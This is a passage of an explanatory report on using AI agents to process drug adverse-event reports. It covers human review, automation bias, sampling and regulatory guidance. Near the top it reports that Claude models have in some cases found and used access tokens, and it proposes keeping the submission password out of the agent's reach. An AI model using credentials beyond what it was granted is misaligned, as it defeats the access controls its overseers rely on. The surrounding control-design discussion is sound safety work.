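A separate program holds the gateway password and releases reports from the queue only when they meet fixed conditions, which can include a person's approval. Because Claude models have in some cases found and used access tokens, the company should not store that password in files the agent can read.

Conventional software should also do the work that needs no judgement. It can calculate the deadline from the mail server's time stamp, confirm that the four elements of a valid case are present and build the electronic file. That file follows E2B(R3), which uses XML, a strict text format. When Pfeiffer and Majlatow's group asked open models to produce process diagrams in XML, many files were invalid even though the system had a chance to correct them, and models asked to alter an existing diagram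 often left out some of the changes. Current models are probably better at this, but a fixed program can convert approved fields into a valid file every time.

Fixed rules also have limits. For example, a rule that rejects reports without an identifiable reporter would have blocked something like the anonymous police tip, but not the same tip with an invented name.

According to Mills, GSK is building audit trails into its applications so that staff can reconstruct how each decision was made. For an agent, the log must include the original message, the instructions, the model version and every tool call. An explanation the model writes afterwards cannot replace these records, because it is also generated text. Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts, but a review that finds a false report after 72 days is far too late for a 15-day deadline.

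Where possible, the company should make the agent's actions easy to undo. Staff can unlink two records in seconds and cancel an email if the system holds it for an hour before sending it. A submitted report is harder to take back because nullifying it does not remove the copies others have already made. Submission therefore deserves stricter controls than any other step.

If the agent fails, the company needs staff who can still process cases without it. A simple program, independent of the agent, can compare the mail server's count with the number of open cases and send any message that has stalled for two days to a person. Staff also need practice, since people who have only approved an agent's work for a year may struggle to code a case from a blank form. The company could switch the agent off for one working day each quarter, have staff process that day's mail by hand, and use their results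 to check the agent's work on the same messages.

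## Whether human review catches the errors

A company can require a named, qualified person to record their approval of an agent's report before it leaves the queue. This sign-off always makes the reviewer accountable for the case, but it prevents an error only if the reviewer has the information to spot it and takes the time to look.

A physician who signs after reading only the finished record, for example, would not notice that the agent had left out the woman's antibiotic. The regulator would receive the same faulty report as it would have without the review, but the company would believe someone had checked it.

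Doctors have raised the same objection to AI in clinics. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that asking clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the business professor Christopher Myers calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also consider human vigilance an unreliable safeguard and suggest ways to design systems that support it. All three are opinion pieces, but considerable experimental evidence supports them.

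### Experiments with known errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers measure it by giving people AI advice that contains known errors. No published trial appears to have done this with AI-processed case reports, and CIOMS notes that pharmacovigilance has little experience of testing people and AI as a team. The closest evidence comes from studies of pharmacists and doctors.

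*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 US pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference image. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. The model is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose images so that its advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. Half the pharmacists saw only the advice, and the other half also saw how certain the model was. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

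| Situation | No AI | Advice only | Advice and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The AI's advice mostly helped pharmacists when it was good and mostly hurt when it was bad. The most important result for safety reports comes from bottles where the AI approved the wrong pills, because this resembles software clearing a serious case. It also has the least data. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the two groups of 15 made 30 of these decisions each and got 23 and 25 right. A difference of two decisions is too small to show that displaying the model's certainty protects against its errors.

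Training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those given error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given advice with errors.

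The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than that gap. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it got only about 62% of the flawed ones right. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

Trust in a new system can also build quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A company that starts its agent on easy cases would give its reviewers a similar early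 run of correct results.

People defer more to AI when its answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer can confirm the woman's age in seconds, but has to read an entire 20-page hospital letter to confirm that the agent found every other medicine in it. Explanations from the software do not reliably solve this problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which a biased model worsened clinicians' performance even when explanations showed that it was relying on irrelevant features.

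Reviewers may not know when the AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it was helping.

Some results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted the AI's assessments in their own notes and found none. But doctors in a clinic have usually met the patient and can compare the AI's text with what they remember, while the person reviewing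 the woman's case has never met her and has only the text on the screen.

Errors in the pharmacist, diagnosis and mammogram experiments were also far more common than they would be with a good agent. CIOMS and AHRQ, a US health agency, warn that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct cases will probably read the next one less carefully. This does not make a better agent more dangerous overall. If 10% of cases contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, 2% of cases go out wrong. If only 1% contain errors, at most 1% go out wrong, even if reviewers catch nothing. But if they catch nothing, the company is paying for review that does no good.

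### What FDA's reviewers trusted

FDA's experience suggests that review works best when the reviewer can easily check the answer. *Trust but Verify* compares two kinds of AI tool that the agency offered its safety reviewers. The reviewers welcomed software that flags possible duplicate reports, because a person can compare two reports and see whether they match. In a six-month study, some reviewers said the software found duplicates they would have missed.

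They were much more sceptical of software that rated causality. In one FDA study, three experts sorted reports into those in which the drug was at least a possible cause and those in which it was an unlikely cause or its role could not be assessed. All three agreed on only 61% of the reports. A reviewer who overrules an agent on causality may therefore introduce an error instead of correcting one. The software also saved little work, because the reviewers would still have had to assess every report themselves.

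Reviewers can fail at even easy checks when there are too many of them. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, head of research Niklas Norén says that software with simple rules can highlight almost every true duplicate report along with a massive number of false ones. He has seen reviewers of such output grow numb and miss the true duplicates. Setting software to flag more cases can therefore make the combined result of software and human review worse, even though the software itself misses fewer.

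### Ways to arrange the review

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a year, marks 10% of them as uncertain, and makes a significant error in 200. Suppose also that a reviewer takes three minutes to read a finished record and 15 to compare it with the original message, and that processing a case entirely by hand takes 51 minutes. The 51 minutes comes from the GPT-4 trial, and the other figures are invented.

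| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case from the record | The finished record or a summary | Omissions, and misreadings that the whole record repeats | 500 |
| Approve every case against the source | The record and the original message | Reports that never became cases | 2,500 |
| Approve only the uncertain cases | 1,000 records and their sources | Errors the agent made confidently | 250 |
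| Check a random 5% afterwards | 500 records and their sources | Nearly all individual errors | 125 |
| Assess every case twice, independently | The source alone, then the agent's record | Errors that the person and the agent both make | 8,500 |

A reviewer who approves every case against its source won't see mail that the agent rejected, because that mail never became a case. Every arrangement in the table therefore also needs a check of the rejected mail.

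The first two forms look identical in an audit trail because both put a name and a time beside each case, but they differ by 2,000 hours of work. A team that falls behind can easily slip into the weaker one without telling anyone. A summary is an especially poor basis for approval. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* warns that a model's summary can read smoothly while omitting important clinical details or overstating the evidence that the drug caused the event. A company can make the weaker form of review less likely by showing the nurse's email next to the record and recording whether the reviewer opened any attachments.

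Reviewing a random sample of cases afterward barely changes what regulators receive. A 5% sample would include only about ten of the 200 faulty cases, and the company would already have submitted many of those. The sample is useful because it measures the error rate with little review work and does not depend on the agent to choose the cases.

Having a person assess each whole case independently of the agent takes as much work as not using an agent. Independent assessment is more practical for a single judgement. For example, a physician could read the nurse's email and record whether the case is serious before seeing the agent's answer. If this took two minutes per case, it would add about 330 hours a year for all 10,000 cases.

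### How many cases to check

An agent may still make errors even if a sample of its cases contains none. If a share *p* of all its cases contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is roughly 3/*n*.

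| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 |

Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if the checkers find no errors, and about 4,700 if they find one. These figures assume that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only three quarters of them, they have to review 4,000 cases without finding an error to support the same conclusion.

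The company should also sample the cleared cases and the rejected mail separately. The classifier that missed 60 serious cases cleared 6,360 of the 10,000, and a sample of flagged cases would include none of those misses. A mixed sample of 300 would include only about 190 cleared cases, which raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 1.6%.

Staff may be reluctant to spend time on cleared cases because nothing seems wrong with them. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial about prescription checking, describes the same risk in pharmacies, where staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct.

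Smaller companies will struggle to prove a very low miss rate. If the software clears 6,360 cases a year, a miss rate of 0.1% would mean about six missed serious cases. To rule out a higher rate within the year, staff would have to read more than a third of the cleared cases. A company could instead collect evidence over several years, but only if the software and the incoming reports stayed much the same.

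A vendor's test results cannot replace this sampling. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén points out that testers often add extra examples of a rare target, such as duplicate reports, to have enough to test on, so the results don't carry over to ordinary work. He recommends a pilot on the company's own data.

### When a confidence score chooses the cases

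Sending only uncertain cases to people is attractive because it takes just 250 hours in the example. Software that codes drug names at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre can already hand difficult cases to a person. This approach works only if the agent tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

Suppose the company reviews the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores are informative, those cases might contain 150 of the 200 errors. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, they would contain about 20, the same as a random sample of that size. They could contain even fewer if the model tends to be more certain when it is wrong, as the model in the GSK translation study did. The reviewers' workload would be the same in all three situations, so it would not show how many errors they were missing.

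There is also some evidence that language models are overconfident when assessing cases. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* describes a pilot study by FDA staff on a single series of cases. The model agreed well with people on clear cases but was too confident on ambiguous ones, which most need a person's attention. It accepted cases as suitable for causality assessment that human reviewers had judged impossible to assess reliably.

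CIOMS says companies must validate confidence scores before relying on them. To do this, a company can take cases that people have assessed without seeing the agent's answers, group them by score, and count the agent's errors in each group. The highest-scoring group needs the largest sample because nobody will read those cases once the system is in use. The company should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since a new version may be more accurate overall but give less useful scores.

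A person should review all reports about a newly approved drug, whatever the agent's confidence score, because the agent may assign a new reaction to a familiar category with high confidence.

### Testing the reviewers

A company that tests its agent but not its reviewers doesn't know how well the two work together. It can find out by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. CIOMS suggests using simulated errors in a training environment to counter automation bias.

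If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The company can also use this result to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers corrected 160 real errors, there were probably about 200 in total, of which they missed about 40. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A missing antibiotic is a better test than a patient's age recorded as 620, and errors the agent has made before are the best test.

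Reviewers may be more alert in a training exercise than during routine work. Planting errors in the live queue would be more realistic, but if a reviewer missed one, a false report could go to a regulator. To prevent this, the company would need a separate program that recognises the planted cases and blocks them at the gateway.

Planted errors also help show why corrections have fallen. If reviewers changed 5% of cases in January and 1% in June, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. A manager who sees only the correction rate could mistake growing automation bias for better accuracy and reduce the checks. If reviewers caught 80% of planted errors throughout those months, the agent probably did improve.

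Another safeguard is a blind first assessment, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's. The evidence for it is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came after their own first judgement. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start, and those who gave their own answer first rarely changed it.

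An experiment with 50 pharmacists measured trust rather than accuracy. Trust fell most when the AI interrupted to challenge a correct decision. Reviewers may therefore learn to ignore an agent that does this often.

Having a person assess a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's answers is still valuable, even if it doesn't improve each decision. It gives the company human answers that the agent hasn't influenced, and comparing two people's answers shows how often people disagree without AI. When the person and the agent disagree, someone else should decide from the source without knowing which answer is the agent's.

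### The case for reviewing less

There is a serious argument against having a person approve every case. Review takes time, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent may add little or even make things worse. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that checking an imperfect algorithm can limit its benefits.

A reviewer can undo a correct decision. In the pharmacist experiment, 8.2% of decisions by pharmacists who saw only the AI's advice were to accept a wrong pill that the model had correctly recommended rejecting. The equivalent in a safety department would be a reviewer changing an agent's correct "serious" classification to "non-serious".

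*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in diagnosis. In a trial of 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that later trials found more benefit from combining physicians and models. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, which strengthens the argument against routine human correction.

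Norén adds that a fair comparison sets software against people who are sometimes hungry, bored or distracted at work. He also asks whether companies repeat their whole quality control process each time a new employee joins. It would be inconsistent to demand near-perfection from software while accepting unmeasured errors from staff.

Human review doesn't always consume the time saved by automation. In the GPT-4 trial, professionals checked every extracted field and still finished 39% faster than by hand. The diagnosis studies don't show that review is pointless for case reports, because the physicians in them had the same written case as the model, whereas a safety reviewer can phone the nurse. An agent's mistakes can affect every case, while a new employee's affect only the cases that person handles.

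The argument is strongest against the quick approval of finished records. In the example, quick approval takes 500 hours a year and would probably miss the left-out antibiotic. Reviewers could check 2,000 cases against their sources in the same time. A company can also limit the harm from wrong corrections by making the more dangerous ones harder to make. For example, one reviewer could upgrade a case to serious, but downgrading it would require a second person.

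### Reducing the checks gradually

CIOMS describes an approach in which a company starts with a high proportion of human review and reduces it as evidence accumulates. The company can check less often, check fewer cases or check each case in less depth. It should set in advance the performance measures and the conditions for reducing checks, so that it doesn't reduce them because of a backlog.

Human review also has to increase when the software performs worse. If the software starts missing serious cases, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case the software marks as non-serious until the company has understood and fixed the problem. After a change to the system, reviewers should concentrate on cases that the change could affect. For example, if a new version reads scanned letters differently, they would learn little about the change from a sample of mostly typed emails.

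With lighter checking, staff also take longer to notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose the company checks only a random 5% of the 6,360 cleared cases, or about 26 a month, and an update then raises the rate of missed serious cases to 1% of cleared cases. On average, staff would need to check 100 cases to find the first miss, which would take nearly four months. By then, about 20 serious cases would have gone into the slow queue. The company should therefore return to heavier sampling after every update, even if the previous version had a good record.

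Reviewers also get less practice when they do fewer checks. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites research suggesting that reliance on AI could gradually give clinicians fewer chances to use their diagnostic skills. This is more a long-term concern than a measured effect. CIOMS expects automation to make the pharmacovigilance workforce smaller and less experienced, much as happened when companies moved the work offshore.

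The mammogram results suggest why that matters, since the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. An experienced safety physician can question an agent's view of the jaundice because they have assessed hundreds of liver cases unaided. A successor who has only approved an agent's assessments may have no independent opinion to compare them with. Blind assessments also help, because staff must work from the nurse's email to a conclusion themselves. A company that sends its people only the agent's difficult cases should also give new staff ordinary ones to process by hand, so that they learn what a normal report looks like before they must spot abnormal ones.

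## What regulators expect of companies that use AI for this work

The most detailed advice on AI in pharmacovigilance is the CIOMS report, which has no legal force. CIOMS published it on 4 December 2025, three and a half years after the working group first met, according to the *Working Group XIV* page. CIOMS lists 57 members, of whom 25 came from drug companies and 18 from regulators, including those of the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and Brazil. No listed member came from FDA, but the list omits one member whom CIOMS could not name, and several FDA employees commented on the draft.

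The report is a fair guide to what European regulators are likely to ask for, although the members wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Julie Durand of EMA helped lead the writing, and in June 2026 she presented the agency's plans for its own guidance on the subject.

CIOMS avoided detailed instructions because it expected them to go out of date quickly. It offers seven principles instead.

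| Principle | What it means for an agent that handles the jaundice case |
|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Check the agent most closely where a mistake could harm patients, such as marking the case non-serious |
| Human oversight | People decide what the agent may do, monitor its results and can overrule it |
| Validity and robustness | Test it on realistic emails, calls and articles, including unusual ones |
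| Transparency | Disclose where the company uses AI, how well it did in tests and where it fails |
| Data privacy | Keep the woman's details away from people and systems that do not need them |
| Fairness and equity | Check that the agent works as well for groups and countries with little training data |
| Governance and accountability | Name a responsible person at every stage, because an AI system cannot be accountable |

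Under the first principle, which governs the others, a company is supposed to estimate how likely an error is, how easily someone would notice it and how much harm it could do, and set its checks accordingly. This is sensible, but the result depends on which errors the company thinks of. CIOMS gives duplicate detection as an example of low risk, because a missed duplicate has little or no effect on patient safety. But wrongly merging two reports as duplicates can hide a real patient's report.

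### Leaving people out

CIOMS states that some human oversight is always necessary, but also that if nobody is in or on the loop in a pharmacovigilance process, the company should justify this with a risk assessment and have measures in place to reduce the risk. These statements partly conflict. The most natural reading is that a company may leave people out of a particular process if it can defend the decision, but someone must still oversee the system as a whole.

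Some steps are easy to justify automating. A program that calculates a reporting deadline by adding 15 days to the date of a nurse's email follows a fixed rule, and anyone can check its answer. Letting an agent reject mail with no human check would be much harder to justify, because nobody would see any adverse event reports it rejected by mistake.

CIOMS briefly warns that systems of several agents are risky because each agent has freedom to act and because the agents depend on each other, so one failure can set off a chain of others. The intake agent that writes "liver failure" and misleads every later agent is an example. CIOMS suggests that companies plan for such failures and include AI in their wider plans for keeping safety work going when something breaks. It doesn't prescribe a way to test whether the agents fail together.

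### Whether FDA's draft covers case processing

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) is a draft guidance. Even a final version would only be advice, and a company could use another method that satisfied the law.

The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include a company's own actions to meet FDA's requirements, so the draft also covers routine case processing. One of its examples is "identifying, evaluating, and processing for reporting postmarketing adverse drug experience information".

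FDA's draft guidance leaves out AI that only makes a company more efficient, provided the software does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. It would probably not cover a program that assigns cases by employee workload, but it would cover an agent that decides whether jaundice is unexpected. Narratives are harder to classify because FDA lists drafting a submission among the efficiency uses, yet a narrative that omits the woman's antibiotic could mislead someone about the drug's safety. A company would be wise to treat narrative writing as covered.

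The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. In July, PharmaVoice reported that FDA had not changed its policies on how companies use AI. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told the publication that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year.

### The seven steps

FDA proposes seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust it for one particular job. For an agent that judges expectedness, they might look like this:

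1. Define the question, such as "Which serious cases are also unexpected?"
2. Define the context of use. The company describes what the agent reads, what it decides and whether anyone uses other evidence to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the agent is good enough, with more demanding tests if the risk is higher.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and explain any departures from the plan.
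7. Decide whether the agent is adequate for the job.

An agent that fails at the last step may still be usable. The company can bring in other evidence to rely less on the agent, test it more rigorously, add data, put controls around it or try another kind of model. It can also give the agent a narrower job or decide not to use it.

Much of the practical advice concerns the fourth step. Test data should be independent of the data developers used to build the model. This would rule out a coding test in which a third of the phrases also appear in the training set, as happened in the Australasian contest.

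FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance figure. If an agent finds 490 of 500 serious cases in a test, its sensitivity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 96.4% to 98.9%. From the 98% figure alone, a buyer with 3,000 serious cases a year would expect the agent to miss 60, but the interval corresponds to between 33 and 109 missed cases.

If a person takes part in the decision, the FDA recommends testing the person and the AI together. Few published studies of case processing do this.

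The draft sets no maximum error rate. The company has to choose one and defend it, preferably before it sees the test results.

### The jaundice case on the risk matrix

Model risk depends on model influence, which is how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Risk rises with either one. FDA assesses this risk using a diagram and expert judgement, without assigning numbers, though people sometimes describe it as the product of the two factors.

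FDA illustrates the idea with two invented examples. In the first, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of medicine. A mistake could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the model less influential, so the risk is medium.

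FDA has not published a rating for a case like the nurse's. Applying the same reasoning to whether her patient's jaundice is unexpected gives roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides and nobody signs off | High | High | High |
| A physician signs after reading only the agent's record | Still high | High | High |
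| A physician compares the email and label, then signs | Lower | High | Medium |

FDA tells companies to judge the decision consequence without considering how they use the model, so human sign-off does not lower it. If the answer is wrong, the case can reach the agency months late even if a person signed off on it. Human involvement can reduce only the model's influence, so the best risk rating here is medium.

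The middle row is the easiest to get wrong because a physician is recorded as having made the decision. The vial check in FDA's example works because someone measures the vials again. A physician who reads only the agent's record has not independently checked the case, so the physician's signature does not reduce the agent's influence.

The consequence of an error can also vary with the drug. FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of harm, so the same agent could need stricter controls for a new drug than for one that has carried a jaundice warning for decades.

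### Asking FDA beforehand

FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss their AI models with it early, but drug safety is a partial exception. According to a footnote in the draft guidance, companies generally keep their pharmacovigilance procedures in-house and show them to FDA on request, for example during an inspection. They may complete all seven steps in the guidance without consulting FDA first. A company could therefore run an agent for years before FDA saw the evidence supporting its use.

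Companies that want to discuss their AI with FDA can use the Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which deals specifically with AI in safety work after a drug is approved. The program is meant to help FDA and industry learn from each other. FDA states that it is not a way to get advice on complying with pharmacovigilance regulations, so a company could describe its agent there but should not expect FDA to approve it.

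Informal statements by FDA's leaders do not replace official guidance. PharmaVoice reports that former commissioner Marty Makary sometimes announced policy changes in journal articles or at press conferences. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas has since confirmed that Makary's informal statements are not official policy.

Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers all AI, so it could apply even to a program that sorts email. Both terms appear on the agency's website during the transition, and a search for only one may miss relevant documents.

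### Guidance in Europe

In September 2024, EMA finished its reflection paper on the use of AI across a medicine's lifecycle. As CIOMS explains, EMA distinguishes between "high patient risk", where AI affects patient safety, and "high regulatory impact", where it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A safety agent could fall into both categories. Misjudging the jaundice could delay a warning to other patients, and thousands of miscoded cases could distort what regulators conclude about a drug.

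On 14 January 2026, FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles of good AI practice. McGuireWoods, a US law firm, says they apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence, including after a drug is on the market, but are not formal guidance. According to Regulatory Focus' *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles*, they include good data governance, testing in proportion to risk, attention to the model throughout its life and plain language for essential information. A company that already follows the CIOMS report would need to change little to follow these principles.

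EMA plans to issue more specific guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting of the group that steers data policy for Europe's medicines regulators. EMA chose a question-and-answer format because it will be easier to revise as experience grows. Public consultation should begin in the second quarter of 2027, so the final text will probably not appear until late 2027 or beyond. When EMA asked regulators and companies what the guidance should cover, they identified human oversight as the most critical topic.

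Article 31 of the proposed European Biotech Act would give EMA the legal task of developing guidance, together with the European Commission, on AI across the whole life of a medicine. Two other articles concern trusted environments for testing AI and better data. The Commission adopted the proposal in December 2025, and Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in June 2026. The steering group expects the Act mainly to affect guidance that the group already plans to write.

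EMA and FDA staff also meet every two or three months to discuss AI in pharmacovigilance, under rules that EMA (2026) published in March. Possible topics include checking reports for completeness, causality assessment, AI agents, inspections and the loss of human skills. Japan's and Canada's regulators may observe. The discussions are confidential, but EMA and FDA have been preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, planned for publication in the last quarter of 2026. Common definitions would help because sources still use terms such as "human in the loop" differently.

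The UK's medicines regulator had three people on the CIOMS group and Japan's had one, so companies in both countries can reasonably use the CIOMS report as a starting point.

### Where the EU AI Act fits

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, is binding law. It sorts AI into four levels: minimal risk, limited risk with transparency duties, high risk, and banned practices. Providers and users of high-risk systems have extensive duties, including risk management, activity logging, detailed documentation and human oversight.

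An agent that processes case reports is probably not high-risk. The Act reserves that level for certain products, such as AI-based medical devices, and for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruiting staff. Processing safety reports is not on the list, and the agent does not diagnose or treat the woman. CIOMS nevertheless advises a case-by-case assessment, with legal help where appropriate, because small additions to a system can change the answer:

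- If the agent writes to patients or chats with them, the company may have to make clear that they are dealing with AI.
- If it also advises a patient whether to take tonight's tablet, it may count as medical device software, which could make it high-risk.
- If AI rates how well individual reviewers do their jobs, that part of the system may be high-risk because it evaluates employees.

The low classification is slightly odd, because a system that screens job applicants faces stricter AI rules than one that decides whether to report a liver injury to a regulator. This is partly because drug safety already has its own demanding laws, which apply to the agent anyway.

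The Act also requires organisations to make sure that staff who operate AI understand it well enough, whether or not the system is high-risk. For a safety department, this would mean teaching reviewers how to use the agent and where it tends to fail.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duty on staff knowledge applied from February 2025, most other rules from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. In June 2026, EMA's steering group asked Commission staff to work out what the final text would mean for medicines. Many summaries still give the old dates, so a company whose agent might be high-risk should take its dates from the amended Act.

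### What is law and what is advice

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US and EU rules on safety reporting | In force | Binding, whatever technology the company uses |
| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act | June 2024, applying in stages | Binding, but probably light for case processing |
| EMA reflection paper | September 2024 | Advice |
| FDA guidance on AI | January 2025 | Draft advice |
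| CIOMS report | December 2025 | Expert consensus |
| European Biotech Act | December 2025 | Proposal |
| EMA and FDA joint principles | January 2026 | Advice |
| EMA questions and answers on pharmacovigilance | Consultation in the second quarter of 2027 | Planned |

Companies' strongest obligations come from the oldest rules, those on ordinary adverse event reporting. If an agent misjudges the jaundice and the company reports it late, FDA can act under those rules without mentioning AI. FDA could not penalise a company merely for ignoring the CIOMS report, but a company that had ignored it would probably struggle to explain how the error happened and why nobody noticed.

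### What an inspector can ask to see

Suppose an inspector finds the woman's case in a periodic report and asks why it did not arrive within 15 days. The company would need several kinds of record to answer:

- the nurse's email, with the time it arrived, and a log of what the agent did with it
- the version of the model, its instructions and the drug label that the agent used that day
- the results of tests before launch, with the pass marks the company had set
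- a history of changes since then, with the reason for each and any new tests
- the name of whoever reviewed the case, what they saw and what training they had
- the risk assessment behind the decision to let the agent judge expectedness
- the supplier's contract and the results of any audit

FDA and CIOMS both support most of this list. If a company has not submitted the report on its credibility tests, FDA expects the company to keep it ready for inspection. CIOMS recommends keeping detailed records of every model version in use, including its design, training and test data, and measured performance. In the EU, a company should also declare its AI in the pharmacovigilance system master file.

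Companies should take particular care to record changes to the system. CIOMS calls for the same scrutiny of a change as of the original system, followed by a period of close monitoring. *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025), by the US law firm Covington, also notes that a company may have to repeat its assessment if the model or its use changes. If developers choose new instructions for the AI because they clear cases faster, they should record that reason and the evidence behind the choice, though they don't have to record every experiment.

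CIOMS also hopes that companies will be able to reproduce the results of earlier versions, which is difficult with a rented language model. The supplier may have retired the version that read the nurse's email, and even the same version can give different answers on different days. A company that reruns the case could therefore get a correct answer without learning why the original mistake happened.

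Inspectors are preparing for these questions too. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international network of inspectorates, has a working group on AI in pharmacovigilance. When its members commented on the CIOMS draft, the group had a Canadian official as chair, an FDA official as deputy chair, and other members from the UK, Ireland and Poland. CIOMS expects inspections to focus increasingly on AI and warns that inspectors will need technical training to assess what they see. Until they have it, they could judge an agent too favourably because its file is well organised. An inspector with no knowledge of AI can still test the agent by reading 50 of the messages it rejected.

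### What industry wants changed

More than 100 organisations and individuals commented on FDA's draft. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarises their main requests.

PhRMA, which represents large drug companies in the US, supported leaving efficiency tools out of the guidance and also wanted FDA to state that it has no authority over them. This would be risky for case processing, where efficiency and safety are hard to separate. For example, a program that saves time by closing invalid cases affects safety if it closes a valid one by mistake.

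PhRMA also asked how FDA would evaluate a system that contains several models or connects to other software. The question matters more now than it did in 2025 because an agent pipeline is such a system. The draft's steps apply to "the model" and its context of use. A company with six agents could follow the steps for each agent and still miss errors that pass between them. Until FDA answers, it is safer to apply the steps to the whole pipeline as if it were one model.

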